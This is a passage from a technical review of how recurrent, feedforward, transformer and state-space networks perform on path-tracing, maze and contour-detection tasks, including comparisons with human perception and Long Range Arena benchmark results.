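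In one task, the network saw the outlines of objects and had to decide whether two dots were on the same object, which it did correctly 98% of the time. Its activity started at the dots and spread until it filled the object. The measure rose with the distance between the dots. It was also higher when the dots lay in a narrow part of an object than in a wide part, which agrees with the growth-cone account of human tracing.

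The match with individual human response times was weaker. On images that Jeurissen and colleagues had shown to people, the correlation was 0.31 when both dots were on the same object, so the measure explained about 10% of the variance. The correlation was also 0.31 when the network predicted which basket a falling ball would land in, and 0.19 when it classified scenes as natural or man-made.

The measure cannot distinguish slow processing from ambiguity. On some images, the area was large because the network never found clear evidence and its uncertainty stayed high until the end. Running the network for longer would have made the area even larger.

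The measure worked best in mazes, where the network had to determine whether two marked places were connected. The network got 99% of mazes right, and when the places were connected, the measure had a correlation of 0.84 with path length but only 0.39 with straight-line distance. People also take longer on longer maze paths, but T-junctions slow them down too, and Goetschalckx and colleagues found no such effect in the network. They suggest that the network can explore several branches at once, while people may have to try them one after another.

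The researchers also trained different networks on dots at most 44 pixels apart and tested them on dots more than 82 pixels apart. The hGRU with C-RBP stayed well above chance, while two feedforward convolutional networks, an hGRU trained with backpropagation through time, and a convolutional LSTM trained with C-RBP fell to chance or close to it. The LSTM's result suggests that stable training alone is not enough to handle greater distances. A vision transformer passed the test even though it has a fixed number of layers, so success at greater distances on this task does not prove that a network uses extra steps.

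### Running too long in mazes

Mazes allow a much harder test of running a recurrent network for longer, because the route can be many times longer than any in training. Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, trained networks to mark the shortest route exactly, using 50,000 mazes of 9 by 9 cells, and tested them on 13 by 13 mazes. Their recurrent networks repeated one block of four convolutional layers, while the feedforward networks stacked different blocks to the same depth.

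At 44 layers, the recurrent networks solved 29.7% of the larger mazes and the feedforward networks solved 22.5%. Both kinds of network had the same depth, so this advantage came from sharing weights. Running extra repetitions had a bigger effect. Recurrent networks trained with 20 repetitions solved about half of the larger mazes when run for 20 repetitions and more than 70% when run for 25.

Their example outputs also show that extra repetitions can introduce errors into a correct solution. A network trained with six repetitions found the correct route at the seventh and kept it at the eighth, but a few pixels had flipped by the ninth. Schwarzschild and colleagues reduced this problem by using the output from the repetition with the highest confidence.

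Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, call this loss of a correct answer "overthinking". In their tests on 13-by-13 mazes, accuracy collapsed when the earlier design ran for many more repetitions. They made two changes to prevent this.

The first, called recall, feeds the original maze back into the network at every repetition, so the network can restore any detail that its own activity has lost. In the second, a change to training, the network runs for a random number of repetitions n. Training then starts from the result and adjusts the weights so that k further repetitions lead to the solution. Because n varies, the network cannot learn an operation that works only at, for example, the fifth repetition.

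Bansal and colleagues trained networks on 9-by-9 mazes with up to 30 repetitions and tested them on 59-by-59 mazes. Networks with both changes solved 97% of the larger mazes, those with recall alone solved 83%, and those without recall failed. On 100 mazes of 201 by 201, the full design solved 74 with 2,000 repetitions. For 20 of the other 26 mazes, its solution had a single wrong pixel.

This is much stronger evidence of a repeatable procedure than the Pathfinder results, because the networks ran for more than 60 times as many repetitions as in training. Recall, which gives the network its input again at every step, was essential here. It is not always sufficient, because the hGRU also receives the image at every timestep and, after ordinary training, still lost the path by step 40.

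Success on moderately larger mazes does not guarantee success on much larger ones. In a preliminary experiment, Bansal and colleagues penalised long running times during training. The resulting network solved 93.8% of 33-by-33 mazes but no 59-by-59 mazes. Veerabadran and colleagues also rewarded early stopping, and their largest mazes were only 25 by 25.

Bansal and colleagues tested what the full design relied on by altering its activity while it ran. When they erased the activity after 50 repetitions, by which point the network had solved the maze, it solved the maze again. When they replaced the activity with activity from a different maze, the network returned to the solution of the maze it was receiving as input. The network therefore keeps correcting its answer against the input and does not depend on starting from a particular state.

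*Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (2026) retested a released network of this type on 32 mazes of each size. The network solved every 9-by-9 maze at every repetition from 25 to 120. Pixels reached their final answer after an average of 6.2 repetitions in 9-by-9 mazes and 19.7 in 33-by-33 mazes, as expected if information spreads at a limited speed.

The researchers then froze each pixel's state as soon as its answer was final, and the network solved no mazes. This might mean that a pixel's state keeps carrying information for other pixels after its own answer is settled. But the output layers also combine neighbouring pixels, so a pixel's answer could still change after its state was frozen. This happened to 2.9% of frozen pixels in the 9-by-9 mazes, which would be enough to make the network fail most mazes when a single wrong pixel counts as failure.

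### Simple rules and mazes with loops

The mazes in these studies have only one route between any two points, so a simple local rule can solve them by filling in every dead end, one cell at a time, until only the route from start to goal remains. This takes many repetitions in a large maze, but each cell only has to check its neighbours. A similar rule would work on Pathfinder. If a network erased dashes from every path end without a circle, only paths with a circle at both ends would remain. A network could therefore handle much longer paths without following one from its starting point.

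*On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024) found that maze networks can learn a goal that differs from the intended one but still gives the right answers in training. Training on more varied mazes fixed some of the resulting failures but did not help the networks solve harder mazes.

Filling in dead ends does not solve a maze that contains loops, because neither side of a loop is a dead end and the network must still find the shorter one. Many mazes in a newer benchmark, Maze-Hard, contain loops. The benchmark has 1,000 training and 1,000 test mazes of 30 by 30 cells, with routes at least 110 steps long. Networks receive each cell as a symbol for wall, open space, start or goal, so they need no image recognition.

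*The Lagrangian Brain* gives the accuracy of three recurrent reasoning models from 2025 and 2026 as 74.5%, 85.3% and 86.73%.

*Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) points out that many of these mazes have several shortest routes, but the benchmark accepts only an exact match with the one that a standard search program found. Some routes scored as errors may therefore be correct.

Methods with more built-in structure do better. In *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026), a wave of activity spreads from cell to cell as in breadth-first search, reaching all cells one step away, then all cells two steps away, and so on. This rule found the stored route in every test maze, so it must also break ties between equally short routes as the search program does. Without any change, it solved every loop-free maze the researchers generated, up to 240 cells on a side.

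*Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models* (2026) describes a model with 11 additional learned parameters that solved 99.9% of the test mazes, compared with 86.9% for a released recurrent model that the researchers ran themselves. The new model's hidden layer settles into something like a map of distances, which a second process then uses to select the route. Without the hidden layer, the model solved none of the mazes. Repeated local updates are therefore enough to solve mazes with loops if they carry information about distance, but the designers built much of that procedure into the model before training.

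## Contour detection in a purely feedforward network

Detecting a contour among scattered elements is less demanding than finding a route through a maze, and a feedforward network can do it. Doshi and colleagues showed this with AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. They had expected AlexNet to fail and had planned to add mechanisms such as horizontal connections until it succeeded, but training it on the task was enough.

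### Twelve aligned elements among 256

Each image is 512 pixels wide and contains 256 Gabor elements, one in each cell of a 16-by-16 grid. In half of the images, 12 of the elements lie on a hidden contour and point along it. The contour starts 64 pixels from the centre of the image and runs towards it in steps of about 32 pixels. At each step it turns left or right by an angle β, plus or minus up to 10 degrees. The contour is a gentle curve when β is 15 degrees and jagged when β is 75 degrees. The other half of the images are the matched negatives described earlier, which differ only in the orientations of those 12 elements.

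Every contour passes near the centre, so a network can learn where to look, but it still has to use orientation to answer.

The researchers compared three versions of AlexNet. The first had random weights, the second had learned to classify photographs from ImageNet (about 1.3 million labelled images), and the third was the ImageNet version fine-tuned, or trained further, on the contour task. They trained a linear probe at each of 21 processing stages to tell the two kinds of image apart, using 4,992 images with β from 0 to 75 degrees, and tested it on 600 others.

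With random weights, accuracy stayed below 60% at every stage. ImageNet training raised peak accuracy to 68%, and deeper layers gave better results. Fine-tuning raised the peak to 94.3%, with accuracy above 90% throughout the deeper layers.

For the fine-tuned version, the researchers trained a separate copy of the network for each stage, so every stage could adapt to the task. The copy with its probe on the second convolutional layer still reached only 59.6%, against 91.5% for the copy with its probe at the end of the convolutional layers. The second-layer probe received input from the whole image, but it could only add up local evidence. In AlexNet's standard design, a unit in that layer covers a region 51 pixels across, enough for one or two elements. Deeper units combine more elements before the probe adds up their outputs.

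The gap between the 68% and the fine-tuned result shows that training on photographs yields only part of what the architecture can learn. Newer architectures did no better without fine-tuning. Probes reached about 69% on a 50-layer residual network and 58% on a vision transformer. The transformer's score may understate what it had encoded, because the probe used only the class token, a list of 768 numbers that summarises the image, and not the lists for individual patches. More training data might also help, since Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025) found in *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* that a related human-like preference for aligned fragments grows with the size of the training set.

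### Does the network use alignment?

A network could score above 90% by using some cue other than a smooth contour, so Doshi and colleagues ran three checks. The first used saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to the answer "contour present". The method works backwards from the answer through the network and discards negative contributions at each layer. The salient pixels were concentrated on the contour when the answer came from the end of the convolutional layers, but showed little or no such concentration when it came from the second layer.

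To test whether the contour elements were salient merely because of their position, the researchers compared each image with its matched partner. They found that the network was more sensitive to the 12 elements when they were aligned.

Even so, the network might have been detecting neighbouring elements with similar orientations, whether or not they formed a line. To test this, the researchers shifted each contour element at right angles to the path by up to 8 pixels. The elements kept their orientations and stayed close together but no longer lined up. If one element moves 8 pixels to the left and the next 8 to the right, the line joining them tilts by about 27 degrees from the path. Accuracy fell steadily as the shifts grew and was close to chance at 8 pixels.

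The sideways shift is the most convincing of these checks because it changes the image and measures the effect on accuracy. It rules out a shortcut based on proximity and similar orientation. But the shift would also impair a network that detected many short aligned runs without linking them. Breaking the contour into four separate runs of three elements would help distinguish such a network from one that links the whole contour.

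### How many elements a unit has to cover

To find out why the deeper layers succeed, the researchers used PinholeNets, the networks with small receptive fields mentioned at the start. These have as many layers and channels as AlexNet. The table gives accuracy after fine-tuning, with the answer read from the fifth layer.

| Network | Receptive field in fifth layer | ImageNet accuracy | Contour detection |
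|---|---|---|---|
| P11 | 11 pixels | 45.6% | 52.3% |
| P17 | 17 pixels | 49.3% | 57.0% |
| P31 | 31 pixels | 54.5% | 61.8% |
| P33 | 33 pixels | 53.9% | 70.7% |
| AlexNet, half the usual training | 195 pixels | 50.2% | 89.3% |
| AlexNet | 195 pixels | About 56% | 88.8% |

The half-trained AlexNet, a useful control, recognised objects less accurately than P31 and P33 but detected contours far better, so AlexNet's advantage does not come from classifying photographs better. Receptive field size is probably not the only difference that matters, though. The receptive fields of P31 and P33 differ by just 2 pixels, but their accuracy differs by 9 percentage points, and the PinholeNets also differ in kernel size and stride.

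Some arithmetic makes it clearer why covering more elements helps. Suppose that each element has one neighbour ahead of it, and that the two count as aligned if their orientations differ by less than 20 degrees. Orientations range over 180 degrees, so a random neighbour passes with probability 40/180, or 2/9. In a field of 256 elements, the expected number of accidental runs of k aligned elements is about

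256 × (2/9)^(k − 1).

This gives an average of 57 accidental pairs, 13 runs of three and 0.14 runs of six per image. A contour of 12 elements adds 11 pairs, but the number of accidental pairs varies by about 7 from image to image. A network that only counted pairs would therefore be right about 74% of the time. Counting runs of three would raise its accuracy to nearly 90%.

These figures apply to gentle curves. Detecting sharper ones requires a wider tolerance, which lets in more accidental runs. Still, P33's accuracy of 71% is about what a network could achieve with pairs, and its units are wide enough to cover parts of two neighbouring elements. AlexNet must be using longer runs to reach 89%, but it need not link all 12 elements. Its fifth-layer units cover about six elements, so they could not link all 12 in a straight contour, which is about 350 pixels long.

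Doshi and colleagues conclude more specifically that receptive fields should grow gradually from layer to layer, because covering the whole image was not enough. When they fine-tuned the PinholeNets with the answer read from the second fully connected layer, where every unit receives input from the entire image, P31 and P33 improved but still did worse than AlexNet. P11 and P17, whose convolutional units cover at most one element, still performed poorly.

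However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of gradual growth in receptive field size. The PinholeNets average their last convolutional map over space before the fully connected layers. This blurs the positions of elements, and the sideways shifts showed that displacements of a few pixels matter. The PinholeNets also lack convolutional units with receptive fields of intermediate size. A network whose receptive fields jumped from small to 195 pixels in one layer would test whether gradual growth matters or only the final size.

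### Matching people on curved contours

People find sharply curved contours harder to detect, as Field and colleagues found in 1993. To compare networks with people contour by contour, Doshi and colleagues recruited 108 participants online. On each trial, a participant saw two displays for half a second each and chose the one that contained a contour. The displays were a matched pair, but the researchers rotated one relative to the other so that participants could not just look for what had changed. The full set had 1,000 pairs, with β values of 15, 30, 45, 60 and 75 degrees, and each participant judged 200 of them.

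Accuracy fell as β increased, but it varied widely among contours with the same β. The researchers excluded 11 participants with unusual overall accuracy and 19 whose results did not follow the group's trend. The results for all 108 participants were nearly the same, which matters because excluding people who don't follow a trend can make the data look more consistent than they are.

A network gives the same answer every time it receives an image, so its errors alone do not show which contours it finds slightly harder. The researchers instead measured how much more strongly its "contour present" output responded to the image with the contour:

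signal = (response with contour − response without contour) / √2.

For example, responses of 2.4 and 1.0 give a signal of about 1. This signal was then correlated with the percentage of people who answered correctly on the same pair.

The network trained on the full range of curvatures was a poor match for people, with a correlation of 0.19, and was too good at the sharpest curves. The researchers then fine-tuned 16 new networks, each on a single value of β between 0 and 30 degrees. The correlation peaked at 0.77 for the network trained on 20 degrees, although the researchers had expected straight contours to give the best match. The 20-degree network's accuracy also fell with curvature much as people's did. Networks trained on 60 and 75 degrees had correlations of −0.49 and −0.63, so they tended to respond most strongly to the contours that people missed.

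The network was not trained on human responses, which makes the match at 20 degrees more impressive. But a network trained only on gentle curves would be expected to do worse on jagged ones, so the decline with curvature is weak evidence about how people detect contours. The correlation is more informative, but it pools all five values of β, so it partly reflects the same decline.

The fit is also further from perfect than Doshi and colleagues suggest. They compare the network's correlation of 0.77 with the estimated reliability of the human data, 0.786, and conclude that the network comes close to the limit. Reliability is the expected correlation between two equally noisy groups of people. A network has no such noise, so by standard test theory a perfect one could reach √0.786, or about 0.89. By that measure, the network trained on 20 degrees explained about three quarters of the variance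 that any model could explain, which is still a good fit.

The preference for gentle curves seems robust. An earlier experiment with 46 participants and longer viewing times, reported in *Feedforward Neural Networks can capture Human-like Perceptual and Behavioral Signatures* (Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez, 2023), found the best match at 18 degrees, with a correlation of 0.695. Human vision may have adapted to such curves because neighbouring edges in natural images often differ in orientation by about 20 degrees. The 2023 paper raised another possibility, that the figure depends on AlexNet's receptive field sizes. This remains open because all the networks trained on a single curvature were AlexNets.

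The models agreed most closely with people when trained on curves of about 20 degrees. In *AI Vision Models Can Mimic a Key Step*, an article from the researchers' institute, John (2025) writes that the models "performed best" with this training, which blurs the difference between accuracy and similarity to people. The network trained on all curvatures detected sharp curves better than people did.

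### Uncrowding

Doshi and colleagues also tested their argument on uncrowding, an effect that other researchers had used as evidence against feedforward models. Crowding is the difficulty of recognising something when other shapes surround it. In a typical experiment, people look at two short vertical bars, one above the other, and report whether the lower bar is shifted to the left or right. A square around the bars makes this much harder, but adding more squares on either side makes it easier again, which is uncrowding. Replacing some of the added squares with stars brings the difficulty back. The usual explanation is that identical squares form a group, which the visual system can separate from the bars.

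A feedforward network that pools information over larger and larger regions should do worse with every added shape. Doerig, Bornet and colleagues, in *Crowding reveals fundamental differences in local vs. global processing*, found this pattern in AlexNet and a 50-layer residual network. They left the networks' ImageNet weights unchanged and trained small classifiers on each layer's activity. Extra shapes never restored accuracy, even in a version of the residual network trained to rely on shape more than texture. They concluded that the architecture, not the training, was the cause.

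Doshi and colleagues objected that training only the classifiers cannot show what an architecture can learn. They used VGG19, a feedforward network with smaller filters than AlexNet. During training, the bars and shapes appeared in the same image but apart from each other. During testing, the bars were inside a row of one, three, five or seven shapes. With its ImageNet weights unchanged, VGG19's accuracy fell to chance when even one shape surrounded the bars. After fine-tuning, one shape still reduced accuracy, but each addition to the row raised it.

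This result was not reliable across training runs. Of eight runs, about one failed to learn the task, and only about two of the other seven showed clear uncrowding. AlexNet could not learn to judge surrounded bars even when trained on such images, perhaps because its large first-layer filters and stride lose fine detail. Two successes are enough to refute the claim that no feedforward network can show uncrowding, but so few successes also suggest that training seldom produces it.

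Not all the earlier work kept the weights fixed. *Capsule networks as recurrent models of grouping and segmentation* (Doerig, Schmittwilken and colleagues, 2020) trained small feedforward networks on the task from the start and found no uncrowding. Adding horizontal or top-down connections did not produce it either. Capsule networks did show uncrowding. They repeatedly adjust how groups of units pass information to the next layer until the groups' predictions agree. Ordinary recurrence was therefore not sufficient for uncrowding, and the VGG19 result suggests that it is not necessary.

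The capsule networks also passed a stricter test. Like people, they usually showed no uncrowding with rows of alternating shapes. Doshi and colleagues varied the number of shapes but left their arrangement for future work, so VGG19's improvement might reflect the number of shapes rather than whether they form a group. The grouping explanation is also disputed. *Does surface completion fail to support uncrowding?* (2025) responds to Moore and Zheng, who found that cues such as one surface hiding another did not affect crowding.

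In people, at least some uncrowding takes time. Doerig and colleagues showed people bars beside either two lines or two drawings of box-like solids for 20 to 640 milliseconds. Both interfered at short durations. The solids interfered less at durations beyond about 100 milliseconds, while the lines continued to interfere. The researchers take this as evidence that people separate the solids from the bars by recurrent processing. VGG19 computes its answer in one pass and has no corresponding improvement over time.

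### A division of labour with lateral connections

The AlexNet result shows that a network can detect a 12-element contour without recurrence. It does not show that such a network can follow a chosen path, because a short run of aligned elements can be enough for this task, as for other detection tasks. A longer contour would even be easier to detect because it would contain more such runs, whereas each dash added to a path is another link that the network can get wrong. The success of large networks on Pathfinder is better evidence about feedforward tracing.

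Doshi and colleagues propose that lateral (or horizontal) connections and feedforward layers have different roles. They do not claim that human vision works without recurrence. "This doesn't mean recurrence isn't important," Doshi told John. They also do not suggest that people learn to detect contours by practising on such displays.

On this view, lateral connections in early visual areas strengthen responses to aligned elements, as in an association field. But a single neuron's response remains ambiguous. It may be strong because the element has high contrast, because its orientation suits the neuron, or because it belongs to a contour. Representing the whole contour requires combining many such responses, which the researchers assign to later areas with larger receptive fields, such as the inferior temporal cortex. Units there would first pick out a few elements that line up, and later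 units covering more of the image would discard the accidental alignments. Lateral connections that favour straight continuations could also explain why people are best at gentle curves without special training.

The proposal is plausible, but neither experiment tests it, because none of the fine-tuned networks had lateral connections. Varying the viewing time might help to distinguish the accounts, since the lateral model of Gintautas and colleagues predicts that accuracy should rise over successive rounds of interaction, and a single feedforward pass has no such rounds. But Doshi and colleagues showed every display for 500 milliseconds, and either process could have finished in that time.

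*Toward a mechanistic understanding of inference in visual cortex and diffusion models* (2026) still uses the lateral explanation. It attributes contour completion in the brain to horizontal connections that spread activity between neurons with similar preferred orientations. It uses the same kind of spreading to explain how diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, turn separate Gabor elements into a continuous contour. A network that draws the missing parts of a contour must work out where they go, whereas AlexNet only had to detect whether a contour was present.

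## Transformers and state-space models reading Pathfinder pixel by pixel

AlexNet and the recurrent networks receive an image as a grid, so pixels that touch in the image are also neighbours in the input. *Long Range Arena* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2020) instead gave models each Pathfinder image as a single sequence of pixels, much as a language model receives text. It compared transformers on long inputs using six tasks, including Pathfinder, film reviews read letter by letter, and nested arithmetic.

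The standard version of Pathfinder shrinks the images to 32 by 32 pixels, which gives 1,024 positions. A harder version, Path-X, uses 128 by 128 pixels, which gives 16,384. With full self-attention, one attention head compares about a million pairs of positions per layer on Pathfinder and 268 million on Path-X.

### Neighbours a full row apart

Flattening reads the image row by row. If rows and columns count from 0, the pixel in row r and column c of an image w pixels wide ends up at position

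w × r + c.

When a 32×32 Pathfinder image is flattened row by row, the pixel in row 10 and column 5 is at position 325, counting from zero. Its right-hand neighbour is at 326, but the pixel directly below is at 357. A horizontal dash therefore fills consecutive positions, while a vertical one has a pixel at every 32nd position. In Path-X, the same two vertical neighbours are 128 positions apart, at 1,285 and 1,413. Flattening also creates false neighbours, such as position 351 at the right end of row 10 and position 352 at the left end of row 11 in the Pathfinder image.

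A convolutional network has an image's two-dimensional layout built in, but these transformers had to learn it. The benchmark's rules forbid pretraining and any added spatial information. Tay and colleagues measured how much the ban on spatial information lowered accuracy on another of their tasks, classifying small greyscale photographs. A transformer scored 42.4% under the rules, 61.7% when given relative positions in two dimensions, and 75.3% when a small convolution processed the pixels first.

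### The first transformer scores

The standard four-layer transformer scored 71.4% on Pathfinder. Ten variants, most designed to make attention more efficient, scored between 66.6% and 77.1%. The lowest score came from a model in which pixels could attend only to others in the same block of the sequence. It was less than five points behind the standard transformer, so access to the whole image apparently helped the standard transformer little.

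All the models stayed at chance on Path-X. Tay and colleagues found this intriguing because they considered the task essentially identical to Pathfinder apart from its length. Models that had already learned Pathfinder also failed on Path-X, but this is a harsh test because Path-X images are wider. A model that has learned to find the pixel above by going back 32 positions would land in the same row in most of a Path-X image.

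Tay and colleagues measured attention span to show that their tasks need distant information. Attention span is the average distance between a position and the positions it attends to, weighted by the strength of attention, and it was high on all their tasks. This is weak evidence for images because the measure counts positions in the sequence rather than distance in the image. A head that attended only to the pixel directly above would have an attention span of 32 on Pathfinder and 128 on Path-X.

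### A memory that runs along the sequence

State-space models were the first to do well on the benchmark. Such a model keeps a state x, which is a list of numbers, and updates it at every pixel u:

x_n = A x_(n−1) + B u_n, y_n = C x_n.

Here y is the output at that position, and training sets A, B and C. Writing the updates out shows that a pixel k positions back contributes to the current output with weight

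C A^k B.

The layer is therefore equivalent to a convolution whose kernel is as long as the sequence, and it can process all positions in parallel during training.

If the state is a single number and A = 0.9, about 3% of a pixel's contribution remains after 32 positions, one row of a Pathfinder image. If A = 0.999, about 97% remains after 32 and 88% after the 128 positions of a Path-X row. Some values of A also make the state oscillate. A component that repeats every 128 positions gives its largest weights to the pixels 128, 256 and 384 positions back, which in Path-X are the pixels directly above the current one.

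The hGRU updates the whole image at every timestep and can spread activity along a path in any direction, whereas a state-space layer processes the pixels once, in reading order, regardless of the path's direction. In the models described here, A is also the same for every image, so the state cannot carry a label across dashes and drop it on empty background. This selectivity has to come from the nonlinear operations between layers, so the model needs several layers to link dashes, as a transformer does.

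Gu, Goel and Ré introduced the state-space model S4 in 2021. Their later version and several related models did better still, as Zimerman and Wolf (2023) show in *On the Long Range Abilities of Transformers*, which compares published scores:

| Model | How it combines positions | Pathfinder | Path-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4, first version | State-space layers, forwards only | 86.1% | 88.1% |
| S4, later version | State-space layers, both directions | 94.2% | 96.4% |
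| LongConvs | Long convolutions with smooth kernels | 93.2% | 96.0% |
| SGConv | Long convolutions with decaying kernels | 95.5% | 97.8% |
| MEGA | Attention and a moving average | 96.0% | 98.0% |

The first version of S4 read pixels in only one direction, so its output at a pixel in the top row contained no information from the rows below. Zimerman and Wolf consider the later change to both directions a key improvement. All five models scored higher on Path-X than on Pathfinder, although Path-X sequences are 16 times as long, so length alone does not explain why the task is hard for them. Dashes and gaps may be easier to tell apart at Path-X's higher resolution.

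### Starting values that fit the width of a row

S4 starts training with values of A chosen so that the influence of earlier pixels fades slowly. When Amos and colleagues replaced these values with small random ones, S4 scored 73.6% on Path-X, compared with the published 96.4%. A simpler model, in which each component of the state evolves separately, fell from 92.3% to chance.

Solozabal, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Spectral Bias in Diagonal State Space Models*, attribute much of this kind of sensitivity to one setting, the timescale Δ. It determines how much time passes in the model between one pixel and the next. In a common scheme, component n of the state starts with the multiplier

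exp(−Δ/2 + iπnΔ)

per position, so its weights repeat every 2/(nΔ) positions. If Δ is 1/64, the first component repeats every 128 positions, the second every 64, and so on. All components then peak together at intervals of exactly one Path-X row. If Δ is 1/50, they peak together every 100 positions, which matches nothing in the image.

Δ also controls how long the memory lasts. With Δ at 1/64, the weights fall to 37% after one row and to almost nothing after ten. Making Δ ten times smaller preserves 90% per row, but then only every tenth component fits the row width. Training can adjust Δ, but a poor starting value requires a larger adjustment.

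Designers often draw Δ at random from a wide range so that some components will fit. Solozabal and colleagues tested the sensitivity to Δ on a simpler task, in which a model had to reproduce a signal after a delay. The kernel was correct when Δ was 0.002 and distorted when it was 0.003. They propose spacing the starting frequencies evenly, regardless of Δ. According to their paper, this let them train a state-space model from scratch on PathX-256, whose 256-by-256 images become sequences of 65,536 positions. S4 reached only 67.8% on that task without pretraining.

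### What pretraining on the same images changes

Amos and colleagues raised the original transformer to about 88% on both tasks with two versions of pretraining. In the first, they hid half of the pixels, so each Pathfinder image provided about 512 pixels to predict instead of a single yes-or-no answer. Knowing that the pixels above and below are 32 positions away in the sequence helps the model fill a gap in a vertical dash. This pretraining therefore probably teaches the layout of the image, and perhaps good continuation, but a model can fill most gaps without following a path. The second version, predicting each pixel from those before it, worked just as well.

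Longer training does not explain the gain. After two days of ordinary training on Path-X, accuracy on the training images was no higher than 52%, whereas one day of pretraining followed by one day of training on the answers brought it to at least 78%. Pretraining on text helped much less. A small language model reached 80.1% on Pathfinder, compared with 74.3% for the same architecture starting from random weights.

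Amos and colleagues then used larger transformers with rotary embeddings, which encode positions so that attention depends on the distance between them. After pretraining, these transformers reached 94.2% on Pathfinder and 93.0% on Path-X, while S4 with the same kind of pretraining reached 94.9% and 96.9%. The transformer's gap to S4 on Path-X shrank from about 46 points with the original model to 4. To save computation on Path-X, Amos and colleagues divided the sequence into four blocks of 32 rows and let each pixel attend only to its own block and the adjacent ones.

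It is unclear how much of this gain came from pretraining. The paper's main comparison gives 84.7% on Path-X for the larger transformer without pretraining, but its appendix describes transformers trained from scratch as stuck at 52%. These results may come from different models, since the original transformer did not use rotary embeddings. If the 84.7% figure is right, the larger model and better position encoding account for most of the improvement on Path-X, and pretraining adds only about 8 points.

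On Path-X, the kernels that S4 learned in pretraining had peaks aligned with multiples of 128 positions, the width of an image row. Solozabal and colleagues observed a similar pattern in a state-space model trained on small photographs, whose kernels acted as local filters around each pixel when laid out in two dimensions. Some of the apparent long-range memory in the sequence therefore serves to relate pixels that are neighbours in the image. This evidence is incomplete for path tracing, because Amos and colleagues examined the kernels before S4 had trained on any Pathfinder answers.

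### Making attention local and smooth

Zimerman and Wolf changed the attention itself. Before a transformer turns its attention scores into weights, their version multiplies each score by

exp(−αd),

where d is the distance in the sequence and α differs between heads. It then smooths the weights by averaging neighbouring ones. This raised accuracy on Pathfinder from 71.4% to 81.6% without any additional parameters to train. They give no score for Path-X.

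Distant pixels still get weight after this change, but a head with a large α can select particular pixels only nearby. Normally, a pixel with a score of 3 gets about 20 times as much weight as one with a score of 0. At a large distance, the multiplication brings both scores close to 0, so the two pixels get nearly equal weight. One head keeps α at 0 and can still select particular pixels at any distance.

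A version that needs less computation limited attention to blocks of 128 positions, or four rows of a Pathfinder image. It scored only 54.6% on Pathfinder but 79.1% on film reviews, where the full version scored 79.3%. Because of the poor Pathfinder result, Zimerman and Wolf left the task out of the experiments that tested locality and smoothness separately, so it is unclear which of the two helped on Pathfinder.

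They argue that ordinary transformers do badly on the benchmark because they overfit, not because they lack capacity or are hard to train. As evidence, they report that large transformers can reach nearly 100% accuracy when the training set includes the validation images. This explanation is plausible for Pathfinder but hard to apply to Path-X, because a transformer that gets only 52% of its training images right has failed to learn the task at all rather than overfitted.

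### How far a short range goes

A bias towards nearby positions helps on the benchmark, so its tasks may need little long-range integration. *On the locality bias and results in the Long Range Arena* (Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2025) tested this with convolutional networks that slide a short kernel along the flattened sequence. The networks had six layers for Pathfinder and four for film reviews. The third column gives the Pathfinder network's total reach in each direction, converted from positions to image rows.

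| Kernel width | Reach per layer | Total reach in rows | Pathfinder | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 positions | 0.4 | 51.8% | 89.0% |
| 11 | 5 positions | 0.9 | 51.6% | 90.6% |
| 21 | 10 positions | 1.9 | 52.0% | 90.3% |
| 31 | 15 positions | 2.8 | 51.2% | 89.3% |
| 61 | 30 positions | 5.6 | 72.3% | 85.4% |

Networks with narrow kernels matched MEGA's score of 90.4% on film reviews, so that task does not require long-range integration. On Pathfinder, the networks were close to chance until the kernel was 61 positions wide, and even then they scored 24 points below MEGA.

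Miralles-González and colleagues express the 72.3% as three quarters of MEGA's score and conclude that kernels of this size generally come fairly close to the best results. This ratio is misleading because random guessing already gives 50% accuracy, which is 52% of MEGA's score. The network's improvement over chance was a little less than half of MEGA's. Miralles-González and colleagues themselves say that Pathfinder seems to depend least on very short-range information.

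The widest kernel's range is also not very short in the image. It reaches 5.6 rows up and down, so it covers a full-width strip about 11 rows high. Some winding paths fit entirely inside such a strip, so the network may have traced those and guessed the rest. It may also have used local cues, and we can't tell which from its accuracy alone. The original transformer could attend to the whole image, but its 71.4% accuracy was no better.

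### Easier images in the training set

The same researchers then trained a six-layer transformer with rotary embeddings on Pathfinder without pretraining. It scored 67.1% with the usual training set, which contains only the hardest images. When they added the easy and intermediate images, it scored 96.3% on hard test images, slightly above MEGA's published result. They cut passes through the data from 200 to 67 to keep the number of training steps about the same, so the gain came from more varied images, the easier examples among them, or both.

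Rotary embeddings helped but were not essential. With the same enlarged training set, a transformer that had to learn a separate code for each position, with no built-in information about distance, still scored 90.5%. A network called gMLP scored highest, at 97.3%. It learns a convolution kernel as long as the sequence, and the kernel's weights need not fade with distance or vary smoothly. On Pathfinder, these two properties, which had seemed important in earlier models, now seem to compensate for limited training data.

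Miralles-González and colleagues did not have the computing power to run Path-X. Easier images might also help on Path-X, because a model could learn how the rows of an image fit together before it has to follow long paths. But each Path-X image is a sequence of 16,384 pixels, so the model would have many more positions to work out.

Vision transformers have a much easier task because they receive the image as square patches. With patches 16 pixels wide, a Path-X image would become an 8 by 8 grid, giving the model 64 positions to process instead of 16,384. Vertically neighbouring pixels would mostly stay in the same patch. One vision transformer also passed the test by Goetschalckx and colleagues in which the dots were farther apart than in training. The early failures on Path-X are therefore a poor guide to how vision transformers handle curves.

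### Reading a Path-X score

A model may score near chance on Path-X either because it cannot combine distant information or because it never learned which pixels are neighbours. The second explanation fits the original transformer better, since it learned the task after pretraining on the same images.

A score above 95% is good evidence of long-range integration, because the matched images offer few other cues and the range-limited networks scored far lower on the smaller version. It is weaker evidence of a general tracing procedure, because the test images are of the same kind as the training images and do not show whether a model could follow a longer path. The results on logarithmic depth suggest that a fixed number of layers can be enough for a few dozen dashes.

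Small differences between high Pathfinder scores mean little. When Miralles-González and colleagues retrained MEGA and a version of S4 with their own procedure, MEGA scored 94.8% instead of the published 96.0%, and the S4 version scored 93.6% instead of 94.2%. The scores of most models that followed S4 differ by about this much.

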